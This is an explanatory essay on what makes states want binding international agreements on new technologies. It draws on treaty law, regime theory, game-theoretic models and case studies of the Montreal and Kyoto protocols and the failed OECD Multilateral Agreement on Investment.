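# What makes states want binding international agreements on new technologies

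## What a binding agreement is and what it means for a state to want one

A binding international agreement, or treaty, is a written agreement between states that creates obligations under international law. Governments have used treaties to restrict some technologies and to set common rules for others. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear weapons tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. In other cases, governments have made only voluntary commitments, often called soft law, through declarations, codes or pledges that create no legal obligation. Many proposals for technology treaties never reach negotiation. Diplomatic skill and the choice of forum explain some of these differences, but a treaty also needs enough states to want to be bound, including those whose behaviour it would change.

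The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the rules for treaties between states, defines a treaty as an agreement "concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", whatever its title, so a convention, a protocol or a charter can be a treaty. Governments often call a text a "declaration" to signal that they do not mean to create obligations, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. But the Joint Declaration that settled the future of Hong Kong, which Britain and China signed in 1984, is binding. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, whether a text is binding depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, and that can be hard to establish.

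### From proposal to entry into force

A treaty starts as a proposal, which any government can easily make. Drafting begins once a group of states adopts a negotiating mandate, a formal decision to start work on a text. The mandate may or may not say that the result will be binding.

The negotiating states then adopt the text, which fixes its wording. Adoption generally requires all of them to consent. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Some forums work by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision by objecting.

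States then sign the treaty. If it requires ratification, as weightier treaties normally do, a state consents to the terms only when it ratifies. Until then, its signature shows that it is willing to proceed and creates only a duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A government can use the time between signing and ratifying to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs. A state can also attach a reservation, which excludes or alters a provision for that state alone, if the treaty allows it and the reservation is compatible with the treaty's purpose.

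Even then, the treaty may not bind any state, because multilateral treaties commonly enter into force only when a set number of states have consented. Some also require that these include states of a certain category.

The convention on the law of treaties went through these stages itself. The UN General Assembly called the conference by resolutions of December 1966 and December 1967. Delegates met in Vienna in the springs of 1968 and 1969, adopted the text on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day, less than two and a half years after the first resolution. It took more than ten further years to gather the consents needed for the convention to enter into force, on 27 January 1980. A companion treaty of 1986, on agreements with international organisations, was still not in force when the UN guide came out in 1999. For nuclear technology, the long delay came before the text was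 agreed. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, notes that more than ten years passed between the first UN discussions of supervising nuclear material and a negotiated statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

"Binding" describes only one way an international rule can be strong. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three. *Obligation* means that a rule legally binds the states that accept it, so that the general rules and procedures of international law apply to their conduct. *Precision* means that the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, allows or forbids. *Delegation* means that states have authorized third parties, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. Each is a matter of degree and can vary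 independently. The table gives some of the paper's examples, with scores simplified to high, low and one intermediate value.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties; Montreal Protocol | High | High | Low |
| 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | High | Low | Low |
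| Agenda 21, the action plan of the 1992 Rio conference | Low | High | Moderate |
| 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

The ozone rules moved up this table between 1985 and 1987. The 1985 convention bound its parties, but mostly to duties worded generally or even as encouragement. The 1987 protocol added precise limits. The convention is an example of a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves the specific limits to later protocols.

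A binding text need not be demanding. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave the strictness of a rule out of their definition, and note that a non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty. Drafters can also soften an obligation while leaving it formally in place. The UN climate convention obliges its parties to act against greenhouse gases only after considering their own development priorities. Most arms control agreements repeat a clause from the 1963 test ban that lets a state withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

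Legal obligation gives states remedies when another state breaks a treaty. The injured states can make a legal claim, the violator owes reparation, and the injured states may take proportionate countermeasures, such as withdrawing equivalent trade concessions. The parties also have to argue about the text and its exceptions, and a bare appeal to national interest no longer counts. Under a voluntary commitment, a disappointed state can only complain and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues left open whether legal obligation makes a large difference in practice when no court can rule on disputes under the treaty. Their evidence that it matters is indirect, namely that states take great care over how they frame their agreements. This is weak evidence about compliance but fairly good evidence about demand, since a government that fights to keep a text non-binding presumably expects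 a binding one to disadvantage it.

### Demand and supply

Demand for an agreement is a state's willingness to accept limits on itself, and the burdens that come with them, in return for limits on others. A government that wants limits only on its rivals does not meet this definition.

In *The Demand for International Regimes*, Keohane (1982) borrowed the language of supply and demand from microeconomics. He took states' desire for particular agreements as given, attributing it to leaders' perceptions, domestic politics and ideology, and asked why states also want *regimes*. These are standing frameworks of principles, rules and procedures, such as the postwar trade system, within which states make one agreement after another.

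His answer builds on a result by the economist Ronald Coase. Coase showed that parties who impose costs on one another can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if the law makes clear who is liable, everyone has perfect information, and bargaining costs nothing. World politics never meets any of these conditions. States therefore miss agreements that would leave all of them better off, much as a buyer who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one may refuse to buy at all. A regime does little about liability, since nobody can reliably enforce it. It helps much more with information and bargaining costs, because it gives states a settled way to negotiate and a better picture of what others are doing and intend to do.

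The cost side of the argument fits in one line. Suppose states expect to make *n* agreements on related subjects. Each costs *a* to negotiate separately, or a smaller amount *r* inside a framework that costs *F* to set up. The framework is worth building when

*na* > *F* + *nr*, that is, when *n* > *F* / (*a* − *r*).

With *F* = 10, *a* = 3 and *r* = 1, a new institution is justified only if it supports more than five agreements. Keohane therefore predicts that demand for regimes grows with "issue density", the number and importance of linked issues in a field. A single treaty on one device may not justify a new institution.

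Under this theory, a state may refuse a treaty because it gains nothing from limits, or because it would accept limits but cannot find out whether other states are keeping theirs. Better information about compliance can change the state's decision only in the second case.

Binding agreements also depend on supply, because somebody has to draft the text, host the talks and enforce the result. Keohane expects a government to do this work only if its own share of the benefit exceeds what it puts into organising. A treaty that would help everyone a little can fail because no government will organise it. Member states also have to provide the enforcement, because regimes have no coercive means of their own. Keohane warns against separating supply from demand too strictly, since the same states usually demand agreements and supply them. The same cause can also raise demand and hinder supply. Linked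 issues, for example, increase the demand for a common framework but make it harder to negotiate, as happened in the Law of the Sea talks of the 1970s.

A state may want a rule without wanting it to be binding. For many technical standards, a recommendation is enough because each country has reason to comply as long as it expects the others to. Governments may also want a rule badly but insist that it be voluntary, for instance to protect their freedom of action.

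### How demand becomes visible

Nobody can directly observe a state's willingness to be bound, but some actions require a government to give up more than others, and speeches require the least. Keohane quotes the political economist Susan Strange, who described governments in the 1970s exchanging soft words in trade organisations while acting unilaterally at home.

A vote for a resolution puts a state's position on record. The UN General Assembly has no formal legislative power, so the vote creates no treaty obligation, but non-binding declarations can shape expectations over the years and contribute to customary law, the unwritten rules that states come to accept as binding. Supporting a negotiating mandate is a greater commitment because it starts a process that the state may not be able to steer, though the commitment is smaller under a consensus rule, which gives every participant a veto.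 Ratification goes further, bringing legal obligations and often a political fight at home. Accepting inspections is the greatest commitment of the four, since it means letting foreigners look inside laboratories, factories or military sites. Inspections indicate what a state wants only if it agreed to them voluntarily, so the weapons inspections that the UN Security Council imposed on Iraq are not evidence that Iraq wanted an agreement.

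The order is only a rule of thumb, since ratifying a vague treaty with an easy exit can demand less of a state than backing a serious mandate. More importantly, how demanding each step is depends on what the state would give up. Suppose 150 states ratify a ban on a weapon that only three states can build, and those three stay out. The 150 have promised not to build something they could not build anyway, and the number of weapons is unchanged. Keohane saw the same pattern in schemes for sharing research, where weak states have much to gain and little to give, so they are often keener to join than strong ones, but the schemes fail without the strong ones. This is presumably why some treaties enter into force only after states in a named category ratify them.

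The number of states that support a treaty is still useful to know, because some states without the technology will acquire it later and others may control a part that the possessors need. Baker, for example, describes the supply chain for AI chips as exceptionally concentrated. He also argues that rules made by a few leading states would lack legitimacy with everyone else, which could make the rules less durable. But the count is a misleading measure of whether a treaty would restrain anyone now, unless one weights it by what each supporter would have to stop doing.

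### Two games

Whether a state wants a treaty also depends on what it would do without one, as two simple models from game theory show. In both, states A and B each decide whether to limit a technology. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher payoffs are better, and the numbers are only illustrative.

In the **prisoner's dilemma** each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does.

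| | B limits | B does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A does not limit** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets 2 by going ahead and 1 by holding back. A does better by going ahead whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both go ahead and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back.

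In the **coordination game** each side cooperates if it expects the other to. (Game theorists call this version an assurance game or a stag hunt.)

| | B limits | B does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A does not limit** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A prefers to limit if B limits, and to go ahead if B goes ahead. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B limiting. Limiting gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and going ahead gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so A limits when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, limiting gives 1 + 2*p* and going ahead gives 2 + 2*p*, so A is always one point better off going ahead, however much it trusts B to limit.

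A treaty therefore has to do different things in each game. In the coordination game, it may be enough for both governments to announce credibly what they will do, and a voluntary commitment might achieve that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agreement has to provide ways to define cheating, detect it and penalize it. With these numbers, any penalty above 1 is enough if it is certain, but the penalty has to exceed 2 if the other side detects cheating only half the time. Keohane observes that states also gain less from deception when they deal with each other continually, over many issues, and can retaliate on one for cheating on another.

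Real governments do not know each other's payoffs and may be unsure of their own. Two rivals can disagree about which payoff table describes the same technology, particularly if one thinks winning the race would be very valuable and the other thinks it would be a disaster for both.

### When a technology counts as emerging

That kind of disagreement is most likely while a technology is new. In treaty-making, a technology counts as emerging when its effects are uncertain, few states possess it and it is changing fast. *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025), which takes nuclear power and synthetic biology as its cases, attributes the weakness of early international rules to uncertainty and to the uneven distribution of capacities among states. Because of the uncertainty, states do not know some of the payoffs, and because capacities are uneven, most of the burden of a limit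 would fall on a few governments.

Binding agreements are also harder to make when a technology is advancing quickly, because it can change between the mandate and the last ratification. Baker expects that controls on AI development would apply only to systems above some threshold of size or capability, and that the parties might have to keep revising the threshold as the technology advanced. A state that ratified such a treaty would be consenting to future limits it had not yet seen.

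## When a common rule is worth more than acting alone

A government considering limits on a new technology has to estimate four things: the harm it suffers from other states' use of the technology, what it would lose by restricting its own use, how much of the harm it could remove by acting alone, and how much more would disappear if other states held back too. If the benefits of restraint at home outweigh the losses, the government can legislate without a treaty. Its reason to want a treaty is the further reduction in harm from other states' restraint, counting only restraint they would not have shown anyway.

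For some technologies, the fourth estimate matters most. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, has pointed out that they do the same damage to the ozone layer wherever they escape. A country that gives them up is still harmed by other countries' emissions.

### Ten states and one technology

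*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines what treaties can achieve when no outside authority can enforce them. Such treaties have to be self-enforcing, meaning each member does better by keeping the agreement than by leaving it. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how hard that is.

In a simple example, each of ten identical states would lose 10 by restraining a harmful technology, but its restraint would give every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. A state that acts alone ends up 7 worse off. If all ten act, each gains 30 and loses 10, so each ends up 20 better off. This is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players, because each state is 7 better off not acting, whatever the others do.

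Now suppose some of the states form a group and do whatever is best for the group as a whole. In a group of *k* members, each act of restraint gives the group a total of 3*k* and takes 10 from the member that acts. The members therefore act only if 3*k* > 10, which requires at least four members. Each member then gains 3*k* − 10, and each outsider gains 3*k* without giving anything up.

| Members who restrain | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
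|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | (none outside) |

A group of four is stable. If one member leaves, restraint is worth only 9 to each of the remaining three, so they stop, and the state that left gets 0 instead of 2. But a fifth state will not join, because it gets 12 outside and would get only 5 as a member. In any larger group, a member that leaves gives up a benefit of 3 and saves 10, while the others continue. A treaty among all ten would therefore shrink to four members, and the ten states together would gain 80 instead of 200. Outsiders gain six times as much as members, so every state would rather be an outsider, and the model does not determine which four join.

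With a hundred states instead of ten, the stable group still has only four members, and it secures 4% of the possible gain. Barrett also finds, in two models, that agreements do little when many countries share the resource. In the first model, the number of members, the treaty's terms and outsiders' behaviour are determined together. The second is an endlessly repeated game in which the parties can renegotiate.

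Making restraint more valuable does not help either. If each act of restraint is worth 6 to every state, two members are enough to make restraint worthwhile, so a third stays out, and the ten states together gain 100 out of a possible 500. If each act is worth only 1.1, restraint is worthwhile only if all ten join. They do, and each gains 1. Cooperation is often hardest to sustain where it would achieve the most, a general pattern that *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) calls depressing.

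In standard models of repeated games, patient players can sustain almost any outcome through the kind of retaliation that Keohane pointed to between states that deal with each other continually. But those results assume that the players cannot renegotiate, and parties to treaties often do. After a breach, the other members may prefer to resume cooperation because continuing to punish the cheater also hurts them, and a state considering cheating can foresee this. Barrett argues that with three or more states, there may be no self-enforcing treaty that sustains full cooperation.

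### A penalty for staying out

Suppose the members impose a trade penalty *P* on every outsider. A state that leaves the full group of ten gets 27 − *P*, compared with 20 if it stays, so it stays if *P* is above 7. The threshold is the same for any group of five or more, because leaving always saves 7. If *P* is above 7, outsiders want to join a group of four, and full membership is stable.

The same penalty can deter cheating. The worst a member can do is behave like an outsider while remaining in the treaty, which again saves it 7. Barrett concludes that a treaty able to deter states from staying out needs no additional penalty to deter violations. This assumes that the other members notice the violation, and detection is a separate problem between military rivals.

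In practice, the size of the penalty probably depends on how many states impose it. If each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 1, the outsider is indifferent between joining and staying out when there are seven members, and prefers to join when there are eight. There are now two stable outcomes, one with four members and one with ten. Joining has become something like a coordination game, although restraint itself is as burdensome as before. A clause that keeps the treaty from taking effect until nine states have ratified it could help states move from four members to ten, since no state would have to restrain itself before the others had committed themselves.

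The threat also has to be credible. Refusing to trade hurts the states that refuse, and a harsher penalty generally hurts them more, so the threat is less believable when the treaty needs a harsher penalty to work. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes a threat that worked. The United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002, and World Trade Organization panels ruled against them. The European Union then prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, timed to start less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

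### The American calculation on ozone

The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s, so the 1987 Montreal Protocol depended heavily on what the United States wanted. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compares estimates of what that protocol and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases were worth to the country. The ozone figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as cited in Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Sunstein compiled the climate figures from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

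| United States, billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, with partners | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Same limits, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol, with partners | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Same limits, United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

(The ozone figures are in 1985 dollars and the climate figures in 1990 dollars.)

On these numbers, the United States, unlike the ten states in the example, would have gained even by acting alone. It still had a strong reason to want a treaty, because its partners' restraint was worth a further $2,202 billion. American restraint alone would have delayed the damage to the ozone layer without preventing it. Without controls, the layer was projected to shrink by 15.7% by 2050 and by 50% by 2100. If only the United States acted, the losses would be 10.4% and 49%. With the agreement, the loss in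 2100 would be 1.2%.

The dollar amounts are less reliable than the finding that benefits exceeded costs. The EPA projected more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165, and Sunstein concedes that the agency may have had an interest in making the agreement look good. His own rough estimate, based on a 1997 Canadian study, puts the worldwide net benefit up to 2060 at about $900 billion, a quarter of the EPA's figure for the United States alone. The estimates evidently depend a lot on the time horizon and the value analysts place on health. But in both sets of figures, the benefits would still have exceeded the costs if the costs had been four times as high.

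Sunstein concludes that ozone protection was not a prisoner's dilemma, whereas Barrett lists it among the problems that resemble one. Many countries cut their emissions before the protocol took effect and by more than it required, which supports Sunstein's view, though he allows that the prospect of a treaty may have prompted some of those early cuts. He also says that some countries would have done less, or nothing, on their own. European governments wanted only a freeze, and poorer countries wanted payment. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we don't assume that all states had the same incentives. The United States was willing to start alone, but others needed some assurance or inducement, and the treaty was so valuable to the United States because of their restraint.

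### Trade restrictions and payments

The protocol included both kinds of inducement. It banned trade in ozone-depleting substances between members and non-members, and threatened to extend the restrictions to products made with them. Barrett thinks the threat was credible mainly because of leakage, the shift of production to countries outside an agreement when members cut back. Leakage makes acting alone less effective. It also gives members a reason of their own to restrict trade with outsiders, so they lose less by carrying out the threat.

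When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties made a largely implicit threat to restrict its trade, and Barrett judges that this worked. By the time he wrote, members had never needed to restrict products made with the chemicals. This would be true whether the trade measures were an effective deterrent or an unnecessary one, so we can't tell from the record how much they contributed.

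Poorer countries objected on grounds of fairness as well as cost. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. Sunstein suggests that some poorer countries also had less to gain, because the extra skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people. The protocol let developing countries increase their CFC use up to a set level for ten years, then required them to halve it over the next ten. Richer countries also contributed to a fund, initially of $400 million, which was far less than the gain the EPA expected from foreign participation.

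Suppose one state in the ten-state example gets no benefit from anyone's restraint. It will not spend 10 on its own restraint, but that restraint would be worth 27 in total to the other nine. If each of them pays it 1.2, it receives 10.8, which is 0.8 more than it spends, and each payer still gains 1.8. Each of the nine would prefer the other eight to pay. Barrett makes this point about the ozone fund, where payments moved the problem of cooperation from getting rich countries to cut their emissions to getting them to pay. Payments also made the trade threat easier to defend, because members were no longer coercing poor states into paying for a benefit that went largely to others.

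### DuPont, the science and American pressure

DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, at first opposed controls. After the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone, a senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the idea was "purely speculative". American consumers were less sceptical and cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs as propellants in non-essential sprays. The ban cost little, but it gave American producers a reason to look for substitutes and left them with less to lose from an international rule.

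In 1986, as work on substitutes progressed, DuPont endorsed an international freeze on CFC emissions, and it later pledged to phase out production. Sunstein says the reasons remain unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company had its reputation to consider. If other countries also restricted CFCs, DuPont stood to sell the replacements in a world market where American firms expected an advantage. The company warned that a narrow agreement would drive production to states that had not signed. European officials speculated that American producers had already developed substitutes in secret.

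DuPont's British counterpart, Imperial Chemical Industries, had great influence on the British government, and CFC exports earned Britain substantial foreign exchange. Britain resisted strict limits until after 1987. By 1990 Imperial Chemical Industries had also seen the commercial opportunity in substitutes, and the European Community was pressing for a complete phase-out.

Accounts of the agreement differ on whether science, industry or American pressure contributed most to it. Scientists reported in 1985 that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957, and this "hole" caught the public's imagination. A major international assessment followed in 1986. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic could read the same studies, yet European leaders accused the Americans of scaremongering. The scientific case was also incomplete when governments had to decide. DeSombre notes that negotiations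 began amid uncertainty about both the harm and the cost of preventing it, and the panel that reaffirmed CFCs as the main cause of the hole reported only in 1988, a year after the signing. Its findings may help explain why governments tightened the rules in 1990, but they cannot explain why governments signed the protocol.

The case for industry's influence is stronger on timing, since DuPont changed its position shortly before the talks became serious in December 1986. But DuPont asked for a freeze, and the protocol required a 50% cut by 1998. DuPont's shift probably made the treaty easier for Washington to support without determining how strict it would be.

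The best evidence on why the agreement was so strict points to American pressure. The policy scholar Edward Parson, whom Sunstein quotes, attributes the 50% cut above all to a group of US officials who took an extreme position and held it for months against opposition at home and abroad. They asked for a 95% cut, the Europeans offered a freeze, and the parties settled in between. The Senate supported the officials by voting 80 to 2 for strong action. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers also helped them by finding that the health benefits far outweighed the costs, which resolved a dispute between the EPA and the sceptical budget office. American pressure therefore came partly from the science and falling costs, so any ranking of the three causes is somewhat artificial.

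### Why the same country refused Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol required the United States to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 7% below their 1990 level. According to the estimates in the table, the country would lose $313 billion even if every other party complied, so better verification or firmer penalties for cheating could not have prevented the loss. Estimated costs ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits, and even the lowest was more than seven times the expected benefit. The benefit was small partly because the protocol set no limits for developing countries and asked for only modest cuts from the rest. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by just 0.03 °C by 2100.

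It is not clear that such calculations caused the refusal. The Senate voted unanimously in 1997 against any agreement that would harm the US economy or leave out developing countries, three years before Nordhaus and Boyer published their figures. Sunstein claims only that politicians had a rough sense of costs and benefits, and even that was politically contested. An early analysis by the Clinton administration estimated that petrol prices would rise by 4 to 6 cents a gallon, while a widely publicised study funded by industry estimated 65 cents. Politicians' view of the cost clearly mattered, but lobbying helped to shape that view.

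Several countries that accepted targets had less to lose. Russia had to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, but they had already fallen to 70% of that level, and it could sell the unused permits. Germany agreed to cut its emissions by 8% when they had already fallen by 10%, largely because East German industry had collapsed.

Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to secure wide participation, compliance and deep cuts together, and that improving one tends to weaken another. After the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land as a condition of ratifying. This concession kept both countries in the treaty but made it less effective. Canada's emissions were still about 30% above its target in 2005. The earlier framework convention on climate change had almost universal membership and perfect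 compliance, but it did not require any country to cut its emissions.

Copying the ozone treaty's trade restrictions in a climate treaty would have been difficult. Almost all production emits greenhouse gases, so a border charge would require working out the emissions behind each traded product. Those emissions can differ widely even between identical goods from the same country, depending on how the factory's electricity was generated. Magraw (2008) replied to Sunstein that comparing the treaties underestimates how many more activities contribute to climate change and how much deeper the necessary measures go. The objection is sound, though it also helps explain why the American cost estimates were so far apart.

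### Pushers, intermediates, bystanders and draggers

Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, observe that Britain hesitated over the Montreal Protocol on ozone but supported the Kyoto Protocol's limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the opposite. A country's general attitude to the environment, or to treaties, cannot easily explain why it took different positions on the two.

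In *National Self-interest*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) restate a theory from 1994. They classify each state, separately for each problem, by its ecological vulnerability and its abatement costs, meaning what it would have to spend to reduce the damage.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers can be expected to demand the strictest rules and draggers the weakest, with the other two groups in between. By the estimates above, the United States was a pusher on ozone and a dragger on climate.

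Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the scheme on two negotiations, using quantitative data to sort the countries. Its predictions largely held for ozone. For the European talks on acid rain, it explained only the pushers well, and most countries in the other three groups were passive. Ian Rowlands later applied the scheme to climate policy and found that 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. This is a weak result, because guessing at random among his three possible responses would have got about eight right.

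Some of the wrong predictions have identifiable causes. Yasuko Kawashima's interviews about the climate policies of five industrialised countries found that political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for cuts regardless of cost or scientific evidence. Britain had responded to pressure within the European Union, and Japan wanted an active international role. Critics have also argued that public pressure, scientific understanding and international institutions explain environmental treaties better than national interest does. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reply that these factors can shape what states want, but that explanations without states' interests cannot show why states react so differently to the same problem. They present their scheme as a first approximation. It also depends on where the analyst draws the line between high and low, which becomes more arbitrary when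 countries are much alike.

States can also move from one cell to another. Cheaper technology turns intermediates into pushers and draggers into bystanders, and in the ozone case falling costs made governments more willing to accept strict rules. Countries whose firms had pollution-control technology to sell also favoured stricter rules on both ozone and acid rain. Payments can have a similar effect on a state with high costs. A state can also move because its perception of the harm changes, even if the pollution does not. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly it had damaged their own forests.

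## Why the investment negotiations failed

In May 1995 the governments of the OECD gave themselves two years to negotiate a treaty on foreign investment, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI). They gave up in December 1998. Poor organisation cannot easily explain the failure, because the negotiators had a mandate, an experienced forum and officials who had been preparing since 1991. The group was also fairly small and like-minded, and most of its members already welcomed foreign investment.

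Foreign direct investment, in which a firm buys or builds a business in another country, was growing quickly at the time. *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (Henderson, 1999) estimates that annual flows grew more than four and a half times between 1986 and 1996, while world output rose by 40%. The OECD's codes already committed members to removing restrictions on capital flows. A single treaty seemed a natural next step, and negotiators thought their main job was to assemble clauses from existing agreements.

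The negotiators missed their first deadline, in spring 1997, and ministers gave them another year. When ministers met on 28 April 1998, they still had no agreement to sign, and they paused the talks for six months. France announced on 14 October that it was leaving, and on 3 December the OECD said that negotiations were no longer taking place.

### What the treaty would have required

*Lessons from the MAI* (1999), a study by UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, describes the draft, which defined investment as every kind of asset, including shares and intellectual property as well as factories. A host government would have had to treat foreign investors at least as well as its own (national treatment) and those from any other country (most-favoured-nation treatment). These duties would also have applied when a government decided whether to let an investor in, which threatened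 the screening of foreign takeovers in countries such as Australia.

Under the draft, a government that expropriated an investment would have owed prompt, adequate and effective compensation. The same rule covered indirect expropriation, meaning measures that leave the owner in possession but have an equivalent effect. An investor that thought a government had broken these rules could have taken that government directly to international arbitration. The OECD codes were already legally binding but gave investors no such right, so in the terms of Abbott and colleagues the largest change was in delegation.

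Governments could list exceptions, but in the original design the treaty would cover everything they had not listed. Governments could not add exceptions later or restore any they had given up.

Negotiators disagreed on several issues from the start. The United States wanted less screening of investors and tight limits on exceptions for cultural industries and regional blocs. The European Community wanted an exception for regional blocs so its members could keep favoring one another over outsiders. It also wanted the treaty to bind US states and to restrain US sanctions laws such as the Helms-Burton Act on Cuba, which applied to foreign companies doing business outside the United States.

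### The case for weak demand

UNCTAD found no compelling problem with investment protection within the OECD. Investors worried more about poorer countries, for which their governments had bilateral investment treaties. In these treaties, two states agree to protect each other's investors, usually with guarantees against expropriation and a right to arbitration. Henderson reports that more than 1,500 were in operation at the end of 1997, about three quarters of them signed in the 1990s. UNCTAD put the total at about 1,700 in 1999, with fewer than one in ten between OECD countries.

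The MAI would therefore have added protection mainly where investors needed it least. It would have been more valuable if developing countries had joined later, but negotiators were unsure how many would. They also worried that a compromise text might set a lower standard than the bilateral treaties and weaken their position in future bilateral talks.

Business groups were important supporters at first but lost interest as the talks went on. They had wanted rules on taxation, which governments soon excluded, and better access to markets outside the OECD. They also disliked the labour and environmental clauses that negotiators added later. In early 1997 governments submitted their exceptions, and even otherwise liberal countries produced long lists. Governments included some exceptions as bargaining chips and others because they were unsure what the treaty would do. The lists suggested that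 the treaty might liberalise investment no more than the existing codes did.

Australia's main parties wanted the country to have a reputation for welcoming foreign investors, but it already had one that did not depend on the proposed treaty. William Dymond, a negotiator quoted by UNCTAD, said that the success of the negotiations "would have the same result as their failure".

Henderson says that the United States pressed strongly for the launch of the negotiations, so the common claim that Washington never pushed hard is wrong by his account, at least at the start. The United States seems to have wanted limits on others, but its demand weakened once it became clear what it would have to concede in return. Europe was in a similar position. Each side came to doubt that it would get what it most wanted from the other, and neither offered enough to remove that doubt.

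### The campaign and the French withdrawal

Non-governmental organisations became interested in the talks in late 1995. In August 1997 the confidential negotiating text appeared on the Internet, and opposition spread quickly among environmental, development, labour and church groups. By the end of the talks, coordinated campaigns were active in more than half of OECD countries. An Australian parliamentary committee that asked for comments in March 1998 received 792 submissions in about six weeks, most of them critical.

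Opponents focused on the provisions for expropriation and arbitration, which negotiators had expected to be uncontroversial because both were standard in bilateral treaties. A case under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) had made these provisions look more dangerous. Ethyl, an American company, sued Canada after its parliament banned imports of a fuel additive on health and environmental grounds. The two sides settled, but NGOs argued that under the MAI any regulation that reduced profits could count as indirect expropriation.

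The case also reminded rich countries that they could be sued too. OECD members had few bilateral treaties with one another, so their governments had mostly accepted arbitration in agreements with countries whose firms invested little abroad. Under the MAI, they would have accepted arbitration claims from one another's investors. OECD countries were the source of about 90% of the world's foreign direct investment, according to *The Political Economy Of The Multilateral Agreement On Investment* (Rugman).

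France provides the clearest evidence that the campaign changed a government's position. In October 1997 a French delegate called the draft "a reasonable agreement". After demonstrations in Paris the following February, largely about the threat to French culture, the responsible minister issued a strong warning. The government then commissioned an inquiry under Catherine Lalumière, a member of the European Parliament. Her report set seven conditions for continuing the negotiations, including a narrower definition of investment and no right for investors to sue states. Prime Minister Lionel Jospin called the draft "unreformable" and withdrew France from the talks. The OECD worked by consensus, so one government's refusal was enough to end the talks there.

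### Telling the two explanations apart

Rugman considers NGOs the real reason for the defeat, though he wrote before France withdrew. Neumayer (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, argues that civil society played an important role alongside the many internal disagreements, and that both the NGOs and the parliamentary inquiries misunderstood what the treaty would have done. Henderson thinks the NGOs' campaign mattered but that disagreements among governments probably mattered more. His ranking deserves some weight because blaming the NGOs would have been convenient for him. He was a former head of the OECD's economics department, favoured the treaty's aims and thought most of the NGOs' arguments were wrong.

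The two explanations lead one to expect different things.

| Evidence | If weak demand was decisive | If the campaign was decisive | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| When talks stalled | Before the campaign spread | After it spread | Negotiators missed the first deadline before the text leaked |
| Which clauses stayed open | Those that divided governments | Those that NGOs attacked | Both kinds |
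| What others did after France left | They dropped the treaty | Those under less pressure continued | They dropped the treaty |

The timing favours weak demand as the explanation, because the long lists of exceptions also came before the leak. The open clauses are weaker evidence, but governments disagreed among themselves about regional blocs, sanctions laws and the status of the American states. After October 1998, the other governments could have concluded a treaty without France in another setting. They didn't try, which also suggests weak demand, though pressure at home could also explain it.

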